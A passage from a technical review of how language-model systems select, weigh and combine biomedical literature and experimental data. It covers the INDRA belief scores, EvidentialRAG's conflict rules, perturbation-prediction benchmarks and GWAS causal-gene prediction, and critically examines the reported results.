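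Lu and colleagues found that adding their reranker to ordinary retrieval raised average accuracy across five question sets by 8.0 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 4.5 for Llama 3.1 70B, 2.8 for Qwen2.5 14B and 1.0 for Qwen2.5 32B. They tested the reranker as a whole, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the evidence levels. Some of it may have come from the reference answers, which they generated with a 72-billion-parameter model they had trained on questions from three of the five sets. Llama 3.1 8B gained 8 to 16 points on those three sets and only 0.2 and 2.9 on the other two, though the pattern was much less clear in the other models. At least one baseline score also looks wrong, since Qwen2.5 32B got only 16% of the US exam questions right unaided, which is worse than guessing.

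The evidence for ViroBioTree is weaker still, because its tests mostly check whether the selected records are of the expected type, not whether they are correct. In the only five tasks that involved a planted contradiction, the full system found 60% of the expected types, compared with 45% without reliability scoring.

META-RAG and Med-R2 were tested mainly on exam questions. These usually have a settled answer, so papers that disagree with the majority are usually wrong or irrelevant, and a system that removes them will score well. The same system could do badly on a gene pair whose relationship is disputed. None of these studies checked the selected papers against laboratory results.

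### Fifteen hundred papers in one run

Selection matters even more when a system reads far more papers than it can cite. Kosmos, introduced by Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues in November 2025, takes a dataset and a research goal and works on them for up to 12 hours. In each cycle it runs up to ten tasks, some analysing the data and some searching the literature. It stores summaries of the results in a shared record, which it uses to plan the next cycle. In an average run, it reads about 1,500 full papers across 36 literature searches, or about 42 per search. No single prompt contains all these papers. If the summary of a search omits a conflicting study, the final report is unlikely to mention it.

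To measure accuracy, the researchers asked scientists to check 102 statements from three reports without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited for each one. The scientists judged 79.4% of the statements accurate. The counts below are inferred from the published percentages.

| Basis of the statement | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
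| Interpretation combining the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |

With only 19 statements, the true rate for interpretation could be between about a third and about four fifths. The lower score still fits the evaluators' observation that Kosmos tends to overstate its claims. Mitchener and colleagues also think it confuses statistically significant results with scientifically important ones. Most causal claims about a mechanism would count as interpretation, because they combine a pattern in the data with what is known from papers.

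The 82.1% accuracy for literature statements doesn't show that Kosmos chose its papers well, because the scientists could mark a statement as accurate if they found support for it in the literature. On a disputed question they might find support for either side, so a report that cited only one side could still have every statement marked accurate. A better test would give scientists the full set of relevant papers and ask which important ones the report had missed.

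### Retracted papers

Excluding a retracted paper should be easier than judging a disputed one, because retractions are on public record. But models rarely identify retractions from their training alone. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted articles. DeepSeek R1 72B wrongly classified 88% of them as not retracted, Gemma 3 27B 84%, and GPT OSS 120B 82%. When a model did identify a retraction, it often gave the wrong reason. There were only 28 false alarms for 34,070 articles that had not been retracted.

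A system therefore has to look up retractions. PaperQA2 checks for them when it collects a paper's details from online databases, according to Edison Scientific. The check can't catch bad papers that haven't been retracted, which probably include most of the 260,000 cancer papers that resemble the products of paper mills. It also can't catch sound papers that relied on retracted ones. No published test appears to measure how much retracted papers change a RAG system's answers, or how much a check helps.

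### Citation counts and journal rank

PaperQA2 collects two other signals of quality at the same time. The citation it generates for a paper can include how many times the paper has been cited and a description of the journal, such as "domain leading". In the 2024 version, the model that summarised and scored each chunk also received this kind of information. PaperQA2 has no fixed formula for using it, so its influence depends on how the model responds.

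The main objection is that citation counts and journal prestige are weak evidence of whether a claim is true. Citation counts measure attention and grow with a paper's age, so a new experiment that overturns an old finding starts at zero. Reviews can collect many citations without adding any data. A large, close-knit group can also raise the counts of its own papers, and claims from such groups were less likely to replicate in the drug screen that Danchev and colleagues used. Danchev and colleagues' results on journal prestige differed from those of Belikov and colleagues.

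Supporters can reply that a system has to choose somehow, and that these signals are easy to get for almost every paper. PaperQA2's citation step uses the citation count only to break ties between papers that are equally well linked to the starting set. Skarlinski and colleagues point out that scientists follow citations themselves, and their tests show that following citations helped the system find the right paper. This is a good argument for using citations to find papers, but a much weaker one for using them to decide which paper to believe, because LitQA2 rewards finding a particular source whether or not its claim would replicate.

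Nobody appears to have tested the second use directly. An experimenter could give a model the same two conflicting passages several times, changing only the citation counts or journal names. If the answer changed, the experimenter could then check it against a screen like the one in K562 cells. The same method could test signals with better support, such as low author overlap among the papers reporting a claim, which was associated with replication in Danchev and colleagues' analysis. PaperQA2 already downloads author lists, so it could calculate this overlap almost as easily as it looks up a citation count.

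## Combining many reports into one probability

Even when a system selects papers well, the model has to weigh the ones in its prompt, and their order and repetition can change its answer. Alternatively, software can do the weighing outside the model. It turns each report into a structured claim, such as "ATR increases CD47", then uses an explicit rule to combine the claims into a probability. Anyone can inspect the rule and recalculate the result, but the rule depends on each source's error rate, which is hard to measure.

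### From sentences to statements

INDRA, the Integrated Network and Dynamical Reasoning Assembler, applies this approach to molecular biology. In *Automated assembly of molecular mechanisms at scale*, Bachman, Gyori and Sorger (2023) used it to combine claims extracted from sentences by six programs called reading systems. The programs covered up to 567,507 articles about human genes, about two thirds of them as abstracts only.

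INDRA converts each extraction into a standard record called a Statement. A Statement gives the type of relationship, such as activation or binding, and an identifier for each molecule. It can also record details such as a mutation or the cell line, if the reading system captured them.

The software then removes hypotheses ("we tested whether...") and resolves ambiguous names such as "ER", which can mean the oestrogen receptor or the endoplasmic reticulum, a structure inside the cell. The readers and curated databases together produced about 6.7 million Statements, of which 2.9 million remained after these and other filters.

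INDRA merged the duplicates, leaving about 900,000 distinct Statements, each with a list of the sentences and database entries ("mentions") that support it. "TP53 binds MDM2" had 2,494 mentions, but 63% of Statements had only one. Mentions of a specific claim also count towards more general versions of it, but not the reverse. For example, a mention of the protein MAP2K1 modifying MAPK1 at a particular site also supports the claim that the MEK family modifies the ERK family.

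Merging puts duplicates in one group but still counts each one separately. Two sentences from the same paper count as two mentions, as do two programs' readings of the same sentence.

### How INDRA calculates belief

INDRA gives each Statement a belief score based on two kinds of reading error. A random error affects one sentence, so the program may still read the next one correctly, while a systematic error affects every mention of a claim. For example, Sparser, one of the reading systems, extracted "MAOA binds MAOB" from ten papers and was wrong every time, because the papers described a statistical association between the two that Sparser extracted as physical binding.

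If s is a program's systematic error rate, r is its random error rate and n is the number of mentions, then

belief = 1 − [s + (1 − s)rⁿ]

The part in brackets is the probability that the Statement is wrong, either because of a systematic error or, without one, because all n mentions are random errors. An older version of the INDRA code sets s to 0.05 and r to 0.3 for Reach, another of the reading systems. Three mentions then give a belief of 1 − (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.027), or about 0.92. More mentions can never raise the belief above 0.95.

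Bachman and Gyori checked these scores by reading the sentences behind a sample of Statements. The table compares their results for Reach with the formula's.

| Mentions by Reach | Belief with s = 0.05, r = 0.3 | Belief with s = 0.25, r = 0.36 | Correct when checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 48% | 48% (57 of 119) |
| 2 | 86% | 65% | 63% (26 of 41) |
| 3 | 92% | 72% | 69% (25 of 36) |
| 6 to 10 | 95% | 75% | 75% (119 of 159) |

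The old default rates were much too optimistic. The rates in the third column are rough estimates from the first and last rows, a shortcut that Bachman and colleagues suggest, so only the middle two rows test the formula, which fits them well. But even when Reach had extracted a claim six or more times, the claim was wrong a quarter of the time.

When several programs extract the same claim, INDRA multiplies their error probabilities. With the old default error rates, which were the same for Reach and Sparser, two extractions by Reach and one by Sparser give a belief of 0.95, compared with 0.92 for three by Reach. In practice, claims that only Reach had found became little more reliable after the second extraction, while those that other programs had also found kept becoming more reliable with further extractions.

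Multiplying the programs' error rates assumes that they fail independently, which is not quite true. Three of them treated the same sentence, which reported a failure to detect one protein modifying another, as evidence that the modification occurs.

Bachman and colleagues also trained random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, to predict which Statements were correct. They scored each method by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average share of Statements that are correct as one moves down the method's ranking. A random ranking would score about 0.73, because 73% of the Statements were correct.

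When both used only mention counts, INDRA's formula did better than the random forest, which scored 0.893. Adding features such as the type of claim, the number of papers and the length of the sentences raised the forest's score to 0.932, above the formula's. Adding mentions from more specific Statements and from databases raised it to 0.942. The forest needs a large set of hand-checked claims, whereas the formula needs only two error rates for each program.

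### A correctly read claim can still be false

INDRA's belief is the probability that the software extracted a claim correctly, not that the claim is true. If ten papers make the same false claim in plain language, the software will probably extract it correctly and the belief will be high. Papers have reported both that the protein GRB10 inhibits IRS2 and that it activates IRS2. INDRA treats these as separate Statements, so both could have a belief of 0.9. Bachman and colleagues leave such conflicts for later work, and say that many reflect real inconsistencies in the literature.

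The distinction does not hold when INDRA handles sentences that deny a claim. The code multiplies the belief from the supporting sentences by one minus the belief from the denying sentences. With three supporting sentences and one denying sentence, all read by Reach at the old default rates, the result is 0.92 × (1 − 0.665), or 0.31. More supporting sentences from Reach could raise the result to at most 0.32.

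The reason given for this in a code comment is that the two sides can't both be correct. But the software can read two papers correctly even if they disagree. Even if we accept the assumption, we should rule out the case where both are correct and rescale the other probabilities, which gives 0.80 instead of 0.31.

Newer software from Gyori's laboratory, *indra-belief-model*, uses the language model Gemma 4 26B to check whether each sentence supports the extracted claim. It discards the sentences that don't and applies INDRA's formula to the rest. Gemma's classifications were about 84% accurate on 501 examples.

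Language models still make extraction errors. In *From Facts to Hypotheses*, Gabryszak, Truong and colleagues tested eight models on 1,767 biomedical sentences. The best had an F1 of 77.3 out of 100 for identifying the relationship, but only 65.3 for identifying how firmly the sentence affirmed or denied it. A program that mistakes a denial for support will count evidence against a claim as evidence for it.

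INDRA's score works well for deciding which claims a person should check first. Lo Surdo, Iannuccelli and colleagues (2025), in *SIGNOR 4.0*, used it this way for their database of cell signalling. For one type of protein modification, curators reviewed 695 sentence-claim pairs and added 235 relationships to the database.

### From reports to the probability that a claim is true

Estimating whether a claim is true also requires the base rate, which is the share of similar claims that are true, and each report's likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the report if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. For example, if laboratories report an effect in 50% of cases where it exists and 10% of cases where it doesn't, a positive report has a likelihood ratio of 5.

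Bayes' rule multiplies the odds from the base rate by the ratio for each independent report. In the K562 screen, 2.03% of gene pairs showed an effect, so the starting odds are 0.0203 / 0.9797, or about 0.0207. Suppose that three papers report an effect, each with a ratio of 5, and one reports none, with a ratio of 0.3. These ratios are illustrative. The final odds are

0.0207 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 0.3 = 0.78

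Odds of 0.78 give a probability of 0.78 / 1.78, or about 44%. Although three of the four papers support the claim, it is more likely to be false than true because effects are so rare. The Beta calculation that Danchev and colleagues used would give a mean of 0.67 for the same split, but it estimates how often findings support the claim and doesn't use the base rate.

The calculation also assumes that the three positive reports are independent. If each pair of n reports has a correlation of ρ (rho), their effective number is

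n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

This formula comes from averaging measurements. The average of n correlated measurements is only as precise as the average of a smaller, "effective" number of independent ones. With three reports and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 1.5. Using 1.5 instead of 3 as the exponent lowers the combined ratio from 125 to 5¹·⁵, or about 11.

| Reports | Combined ratio | Probability that the claim is true |
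|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2.0% |
| One positive | 5 | 9.4% |
| Three independent positives | 125 | 72% |
| Three independent positives and one contrary | 37.5 | 44% |
| Three correlated positives and one contrary | 3.4 | 6.5% |

As the number of reports with a correlation of 0.5 grows, their effective number approaches 2, so they could raise the probability no higher than about 13% if the contrary report remained.

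Using the effective number as an exponent is an approximation, because the papers report "effect" or "no effect" rather than measurements that one can average. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the three papers describe the same experiment and a 50% chance that they describe three separate ones. The correlation between any two is again 0.5. With the reporting rates of 50% and 10%, all three would be positive 31% of the time if the claim were true and 5.05% of the time if it were false. The combined ratio is then 6.2 instead of 11, and the final probability is 3.7% instead of 6.5%.

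The correlation should also exclude agreement that arises because the claim is true, because competent laboratories will tend to agree about a real effect even if they share nothing. It should include only the dependence that remains once we know whether the claim is true, which can come from shared samples, methods or mistakes. Shared authors may be a sign of this dependence, but no one has established how much correlation they imply.

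The result also depends on the other inputs. If the starting probability is 10% instead of 2.03%, which might be reasonable for pairs that biologists chose to test, the four independent reports give 81% instead of 44%. With the starting probability kept at 2.03%, lowering the ratio for a positive report from 5 to 3 reduces the result from 44% to 14%.

A ratio of 5 is also much higher than the only one we can calculate from Newsham and colleagues' gene-pair experiment, in which true pairs were about 1.05 times as likely as false ones to have at least one passage. A passage reporting a successful intervention should have a higher ratio, but they did not measure it.

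### Keeping conflict separate from ignorance

A probability of 44% can result from very little evidence or from strong evidence on both sides. EvidentialRAG, which Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026), in *EVIDENTIALRAG*, introduced in July 2026, tries to keep track of the difference. A small model, Llama 3 8B, reads each passage separately, identifies possible answers and gives each answer an evidence score. These scores define a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes. If there are M possible answers and T is the sum of a passage's scores, then

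- support for an answer = its score / (T + M)
- uncertainty = M / (T + M)

An irrelevant passage gets scores of zero and an uncertainty of 1. Suppose the question is whether gene A affects gene B. One passage scores 8 for "yes" and 0 for "no", so its support for "yes" is 8 / 10 = 0.8 and its uncertainty is 0.2. Another scores 0 for "yes" and 3 for "no", so its support for "no" is 0.6 and its uncertainty is 0.4.

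The program multiplies each of the first passage's values by each of the second's:

- 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 is conflict, because one passage supports "yes" and the other "no".
- 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 supports "yes", because the second passage is uncertain.
- 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 supports "no", because the first passage is uncertain.
- 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 is uncertainty in both.

The main choice is how to handle the 0.48 of conflict. Dempster's rule, the classical method, discards it and rescales the rest. *BayesRAG* (2026) uses this rule unless the conflict is extreme. Yager's rule, which *InfoGatherer* (2026) adopts, adds all of the conflict to the uncertainty. EvidentialRAG adds only a fraction λ of the conflict to the uncertainty, normally 0.6, and divides the remaining conflict between the answers in proportion to their support.

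| Rule | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| EvidentialRAG | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Yager | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.56 |

The program combines each further passage with the result so far. A larger model, Llama 3 70B, then answers directly if the final uncertainty is below 0.35, describes the disagreement if it is between 0.35 and 0.65, and declines to answer if it is higher. In the example, EvidentialRAG would describe the disagreement, but with Dempster's rule and the same thresholds it would answer "yes".

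The order of the passages also affects this rule's result. Suppose two passages each give 0.8 to "yes" and a third gives 0.8 to "no". If the dissenting passage comes last, the final uncertainty is 0.47 and the model describes the disagreement. If it comes first or second, the uncertainty is 0.22 and the model answers "yes". INDRA's formula and Bayes' rule don't have this problem, because they multiply their terms and the order of multiplication doesn't change the result.

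EvidentialRAG also counts duplicates in full, so two copies of a passage that gives 0.8 to "yes" combine to 0.96. It has no base rate, so it would treat a rare kind of effect the same as a common one.

### How well EvidentialRAG worked

Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha tested the system on general questions, not biology. The table shows its results on questions from the CRAG benchmark that have ambiguous or contradictory evidence. Corrective RAG is an earlier method that checks the quality of retrieved passages and tries to fix poor retrieval.

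| System | Answers with an unsupported or contradicted claim | Conflicts acknowledged and explained | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 68.4% | 12.1% | 5.2% |
| Corrective RAG | 45.3% | 35.2% | 25.1% |
| EvidentialRAG | 34.8% | 51.2% | 39.2% |

Much of the improvement in the first column could come from the system declining to answer more often. If abstentions contained no false or unsupported claims, the error rate among the remaining answers was about 57% for EvidentialRAG and 60% for Corrective RAG. Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha note that a separate measure of factual accuracy also rose, from 38.5 to 47.1. Part of the improvement in explaining conflicts comes from the system's design, since it prompts the model to describe them when uncertainty is moderate.

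The error rate depended on how the system handled conflict. With Dempster's rule it was 45.6%, about the same as Corrective RAG's. With Yager's rule, which moves all the conflict into uncertainty, it was 35.2%, so there is little reason to prefer a λ of 0.6. Removing the step that chooses between the three kinds of response had an even larger effect, raising the error rate to 54.1%.

On ordinary CRAG questions, EvidentialRAG matched the reference answer 53.8% of the time, compared with 54.1% for Corrective RAG. The method therefore lost little accuracy when conflict wasn't the main problem. But both Llama models date from 2024, and a stronger model might handle conflicting passages better without a separate rule. In *BELIEF*, Zong, Ning and colleagues (2026) propose a related method for biomedical questions with a fixed set of answers.

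### Explicit rules and the model's own judgement

An explicit rule makes it easier to see why an answer changed. A biologist who thinks two papers describe the same experiment can merge them and recalculate. A model that weighs papers inside its prompt can only generate an explanation. *SKiM-GPT*, a system that evaluates biomedical hypotheses, displays the abstracts it used, a score and the model's written justification. These help a reader check the evidence, but the justification may not describe what determined the score. In Naphade's test, Llama 3.1 70B usually misidentified the document that had influenced it most.

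A rule can also produce a probability that looks measured but depends on guessed error rates. INDRA's developers could estimate reading errors by checking sentences, but estimating how often published claims are true requires experiments. Error rates from one field may not apply to another, and few claims have known answers. *HypothesisMed* (2026) reports that confidence values from its system for combining biomedical answers were poorly calibrated, so they couldn't serve as probabilities. Someone would need to test a rule's output on claims that weren't used to set its error rates.

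The model's own judgement has an advantage over a rule when the extraction step has no field for a relevant detail. A model reading the full passage can take into account that a drug was toxic at the dose used or that a control failed. Adding fields for such details helps the rule, but it leaves fewer reports that match exactly, which makes error rates harder to estimate.

Recording one extra field, such as a mutation, sometimes resolves a conflict between reports. Bachman and colleagues describe some reports that the gene BRAF raises the activity of another gene, MITF, and others that BRAF lowers it. The increase involves a cancer-causing mutant form of BRAF, while the decrease involves the normal form in melanocytes, the cells that make skin pigment. A rule that used only the gene names would treat the two claims as evidence against each other, but INDRA can keep them apart because its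 Statements can record mutations.

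## Conditioning on cell type, measured data and curated networks

Software that records the cell type behind each report can also search by it. For a question about ATR and CD47 in K562 cells, it could look first for papers on K562, then other leukaemias, then any cell type, and label each passage by how closely its cell type matches. Newsham and colleagues proposed a search of this kind, but no one appears to have published a test of one against a laboratory screen.

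The main obstacle to filtering by cell type is that few papers will match. Most of the drug–gene claims Danchev and colleagues examined had only one supporting paper, so a strict filter would often leave no papers in the prompt. A looser ranking keeps papers on other cell types, but the model then has to discount them, and Gemma 2 showed no sign of doing so.

Several recent systems avoid this problem by retrieving measured results from similar experiments, or relations from curated databases, instead of papers. An example of such a relation is "these two proteins belong to the same complex".

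### PerturbQA and SUMMER

*Contextualizing Biological Perturbation Experiments Through Language* (Wu, Littman and colleagues, 2025) introduced PerturbQA, a benchmark built from Perturb-seq screens in K562, RPE1, the liver cancer line HepG2 and the T-cell line Jurkat. In one task, a model predicts whether lowering one gene's activity changes another's. In another task, it is given pairs where there is a change and predicts whether the other gene's activity rises or falls. A quarter of the lowered genes are held out for testing, so the model can use the results of lowering other genes in the same cells, but not the gene in question.

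The researchers calculated AUROC within each measured gene, as Yuan and colleagues did, and averaged the results.

Their own method, SUMMER, has three steps.

1. **Summarise.** Llama 3 70B reads database entries about each gene and writes two summaries, one of what the gene may affect and one of what may affect it.
2. **Retrieve.** The program finds up to 15 measured pairs that resemble the pair in question. Two genes count as similar if they share many neighbours in a knowledge graph. Up to five pairs match on both genes, five on the lowered gene and five on the measured gene.
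3. **Answer.** The smaller Llama 3 8B reads the summaries and the measured outcomes, picks out the most similar cases and answers a series of guiding questions.

For ATR and CD47, SUMMER might retrieve the effect of lowering expression of the related gene ATM on CD47 in K562 cells. It retrieves no papers, partly because most are behind paywalls.

The table shows AUROCs for predicting whether a gene's activity changes.

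| Method | K562 | RPE1 | HepG2 | Jurkat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" if the two proteins are known to interact | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Model with gene summaries but no outcomes | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Average of the retrieved outcomes, no model | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| SUMMER | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

With summaries alone, the model did no better than guessing. Averaging the retrieved outcomes, with no language model at the answering stage, matched SUMMER in RPE1 and came close in K562. The model improved on averaging by more in HepG2 and Jurkat. The second row isn't fully comparable, because the researchers also changed the questions when they removed the outcomes.

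On the direction of change, SUMMER scored 0.62 to 0.66 in the four cell lines, while averaging the outcomes scored 0.50. This gap may be weak evidence that the model was reasoning. Averaging scored exactly 0.50 in every dataset, with no variation between runs, which is what a method would score if it gave every pair the same answer, so it may not have been predicting direction at all. GEARS, a neural network trained on the screens, is a better comparison. It scored 0.64 in K562, where SUMMER scored 0.62.

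Wu and colleagues read 300 of SUMMER's answers and often found causal links in the wrong direction. If C acts on B, lowering B should not affect C or a gene related to C. The model sometimes predicted that it would, because it failed to account for C being upstream of B.

A later result suggests that training can help more than retrieval. In *Enhancing Biological Reasoning in LLMs via Synthetic Reasoning Traces for Cellular Perturbation*, Phillips, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o4-mini the outcomes of the training experiments and asked it to explain them. They kept only the explanations that a second model rated "excellent". Without retrieval, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on these explanations scored 0.70 to 0.79 on the first task, compared with 0.59 or 0.60 when trained on the outcomes alone. The explanations helped even though some were partly inaccurate,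 so the model may have learned useful associations between genes without learning the true mechanisms.

### Averaging over a gene's neighbours

If two proteins are parts of one complex, removing either can disable it, so lowering either gene should have similar effects on the cell. Fawkes, Hodgson and Hartford (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs and Reasoning LLMs for Finding Simple Yet Effective Transcriptomic Perturbation*, turned this idea into a very simple predictor. To predict what happens when researchers lower gene A, it finds A's neighbours in a knowledge graph and averages what happened when researchers lowered each of them:

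predicted change = (change₁ + change₂ + … + changeₙ) / n

Suppose A has three neighbours, and lowering them changed gene B by −0.6, −0.3 and 0 respectively. The prediction for B is then −0.3. The method uses database relations to select the experiments, then bases the prediction on their measured outcomes, without modelling how A might affect B.

Fawkes and colleagues scored the method by the correlation between predicted and measured changes across genes. It beat GEARS and most of the other trained models they compared. They then had language models edit the list of neighbours, adding genes that should have similar effects and removing those that shouldn't. They trained one model, Qwen3 4B, by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for edits that improved the prediction.

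| Prediction from | K562 | Jurkat |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours in the graph | 0.597 | 0.490 |
| Neighbours edited by untrained Qwen3 4B | 0.593 | 0.486 |
| Neighbours edited by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.599 | 0.497 |
| Neighbours edited by trained Qwen3 4B | 0.617 | 0.504 |
| A repeat of the same experiment (estimated) | 0.737 | 0.648 |

In K562, the trained model closed about 14% of the gap between the plain graph and a repeat experiment, and in Jurkat it closed 9%. Some of what it learned carried over between cell lines, since a version trained without K562 still scored 0.608 there, but the plain average accounted for most of the performance.

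The researchers also examined LangPert, an earlier system that asks a language model to name similar genes from memory. Between 30% and 50% of the genes it chose were already neighbours in the graphs. When the researchers kept only those genes, the predictions were about as good, so the model's other suggestions had contributed little or nothing.

Two of these four graphs came from earlier perturbation screens, so some of the predictor's success may come from experimental data encoded in the graphs rather than from what biologists have written.

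### Asking several times for regulators

*MechPert* (Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues, 2026) builds on LangPert. The researchers were concerned that a model asked for similar genes will name genes that appear together in papers, regardless of which affects the other. They therefore ask the model for two lists, one of genes similar to the target and one of genes that may regulate it, with a confidence score for each regulator. They ask three times and favour genes that come up repeatedly. The program then looks up the measured effects of lowering the chosen genes' expression and averages them, giving each similar gene full weight and weighting each regulator by its confidence score.

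With 50 measured perturbations, the average correlation across four cell lines was 0.528 for LangPert, 0.553 for MechPert with equal weights and 0.583 for MechPert with confidence weights. With 800, the correlations were 0.605, 0.634 and 0.620, so confidence weights made MechPert's predictions slightly worse than equal weights did.

It isn't clear that asking about regulation caused the improvement. The method differed from LangPert both in adding regulators and in asking three times instead of once. A fair control would ask three times for similar genes only. The averaging also ignores whether a regulator activates or represses its target. If R represses A, lowering R raises A, which may have the opposite effects to lowering A. Including R in the average could then push the prediction the wrong way.

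The new questions seemed to help in one case. The gene NVL has a relative, VCP, that does a different job in another part of the cell. LangPert's approach confused the two, and its prediction for NVL in HepG2 cells had a correlation of −0.67 with the measured result. MechPert correctly placed NVL in the nucleolus, where cells assemble ribosomes.

Boubnovski Martell and colleagues also used MechPert to choose which 50 genes to perturb first in a new screen, and report a 46% improvement in K562 over choosing the best-connected genes. Their text gives MechPert's score as 0.336, but their table gives 0.536. Only the lower figure matches the 46% improvement, and it is below the 0.404 for choosing genes at random. Random choice scored higher than MechPert in Jurkat and HepG2, but not in RPE1.

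### Pathways chosen for the cell

A knowledge graph combines relations from many kinds of cell, so a path through it may depend on a gene that is nearly silent in the cell in question. PertReason, the benchmark on which Kim and colleagues compared chains of regulatory links, adjusts the graph for each cell by multiplying the weight of each link by a factor for each of the two genes it connects. The factor is close to 1 if the gene is normally active in that cell and much lower if it isn't. For example, the weight of a link between two genes with factors of 0.9 would fall from 0.8 to 0.65, or to 0.07 if the second gene's factor were 0.1. PertReason then searches for the strongest paths from the perturbed gene to the measured one.

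The model therefore receives database relations chosen using measurements of the untreated cells. It receives no papers or outcomes of similar experiments, although INDRA, which supplies the direction of many of the relations, extracted some of them from papers.

Adding these paths raised the trained model's average accuracy slightly, but accuracy rose in five of the ten test sets and fell in the other five. The largest gain, from 71.0% to 74.3%, was on new genetic perturbations in new cells. Context should help most there, but this is only one test set.

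Kim and colleagues also gave the model paths that they had filtered to match the measured result. Multiplying the signs along such a path shows whether the gene rose or fell, but the model's accuracy was only 79.2%, so it was evidently not following the paths reliably.

Paths improved explanations far more than answers. An untrained Qwen3 4B mentioned 13.5% of the links in the reference pathway without paths and 84.0% with them, but its accuracy rose only from 34.3% to 36.4%, where guessing gives 33.3%. For more than half of the questions, it gave an acceptable pathway but a wrong answer.

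When the fully trained model received no paths, 42% of its responses gave a correct answer but a pathway that failed the test. Some of those pathways may still have been valid, because cells can reach the same result by several routes. An expert who checked 160 of the reference pathways found support for 58% and was uncertain about 39%.

Training on outcomes without explanations raised the model's accuracy to 61.3%. Adding explanations and reinforcement learning raised it to 70.4%, so the outcomes alone accounted for about three quarters of the final model's advantage over guessing. Outcomes alone helped much less in Phillips and colleagues' test. Scoring may explain the difference, because learning which genes usually respond raises a model's score on PertReason but not its AUROC on PerturbQA.

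### Results from other cell lines

Measured results exist for only some cells, so a system will often have to use results from other cells. *PertMind* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3 4B on Tahoe-100M, a collection of drug experiments covering about 100 million cells. Given a drug, a cell line and a gene, the model predicts whether the gene's activity rises, falls or doesn't reliably change. The prompt includes database relations about the drug and gene, along with measured results from other cell lines. Some of these results may be for the same drug and gene.

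This makes leakage a serious risk, so the researchers took several precautions.

- They set aside five cell lines before writing any questions and used them only for the final test.
- The program never retrieves the result in question, a repeat of it, or any result from the five test lines.
- It chooses which pathways to show without looking at the outcomes.
- The model earns a small extra reward for predicting how a pathway responds. The researchers leave the gene in question out when they calculate the correct pathway answer, so this reward can't give the main answer away.

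A correct answer about the gene earns 1 point, a correct set of pathway answers earns up to 0.15, and a readable format earns 0.05. The model therefore can't make up for a wrong answer about the gene with good pathway answers and formatting.

PertMind matched or slightly beat a system that used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger model from Google. Adding pathways to the prompt without rewarding the model for predicting them did not improve its performance. When the researchers shuffled the pathway labels used for the reward, the model did worse than it had before reinforcement learning. The model therefore seems to have learned real information from the correct labels.

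These precautions keep the test cells' results out of the prompt, but they don't show that the model does more than copy results from other cells. If a drug lowers a gene's expression in most of the cell lines tested, predicting the same for a new line would usually be right. PertMind's comparisons include random guessing and several trained models, but not this simple rule, and none of its six versions omits the retrieved results. The rule would probably work well where cell types respond alike and fail where they differ, which is where a biologist most needs help.

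### Naming the gene behind a trait

A genome-wide association study (GWAS) compares the DNA of many people to find variants that are more common in those with a trait, such as high cholesterol. Each associated region, or locus, usually contains several genes, and the causal question is which one affects the trait. The simplest method is to choose the gene nearest the variant, which was correct for 56% of the 397 variants in a standard test set, according to *Bio-BLIP*.

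In *Large language models identify causal genes in complex trait GWAS*, Shringarpure, Wang and colleagues gave models only the trait and an alphabetical list of nearby genes, with no retrieval. The table shows F1 scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and for PoPS, a statistical method that combines gene features with genome-wide association data.

| Test set | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | PoPS | Nearest gene |
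|---|---|---|---|
| 641 loci from studies published after April 2023 | 0.66 | – | 0.44 |
| 1,348 loci from an earlier benchmark | 0.60 | 0.50 | – |
| Unpublished 23andMe studies | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| New loci in those studies | 0.48 | 0.52 | – |

Claude's large lead almost disappeared on the unpublished data, and PoPS did better on the new loci. Shringarpure and colleagues stress that Claude did no worse on new loci than on known ones, so it wasn't just repeating published associations. But a new locus can contain a gene that biologists have studied for decades, so Claude might have read that the gene affects cholesterol without having seen the association. The answer key is also indirect, because it names the gene with a nearby protein-changing variant rather than a gene confirmed by experiment.

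The researchers also combined Claude with the simpler methods. They report that the combinations improved on the nearest gene by 48%, to 0.67, and on PoPS by 17%, to 0.59. Claude alone had scored 0.66 and 0.60 on those sets, so adding the simpler methods gained almost nothing.

The original study proposed retrieval as the next step. A follow-up with the smaller Qwen2.5 reported an F1 of 0.795 with retrieved literature and 0.806 with the distance from the variant to each gene. Using both gave little further gain. However, experts often compile answer keys for this task from the literature, so a search may simply find the paper the answer came from.

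In *V2G*, Baichoo, Sarkar and Wang (2026) ran a much more informative test. Their system collects genetic evidence about each gene and combines it into a score. GPT-5.2 then ranks the genes using the scores and a few yes/no indicators. The table shows how often it chose the right gene at 135 loci.

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Nearest gene | 61.5% |
| Highest evidence score, no model | 71.1% |
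| GPT-5.2 with names and evidence | 79.3% |
| GPT-5.2 with names only | 86.4% |
| GPT-5.2 with each name attached to another gene's evidence | 28.4% |

Wherever GPT-5.2 corrected the scores' first choice, it also gave the right answer from the names alone (fourth row), so its improvement on the scores doesn't show that it reasoned about the evidence. At one cholesterol locus, TDRD15 scored highest, but the model chose APOB, the correct gene. It explained that APOB encodes a structural protein of cholesterol-carrying particles, a fact that was not in the evidence.

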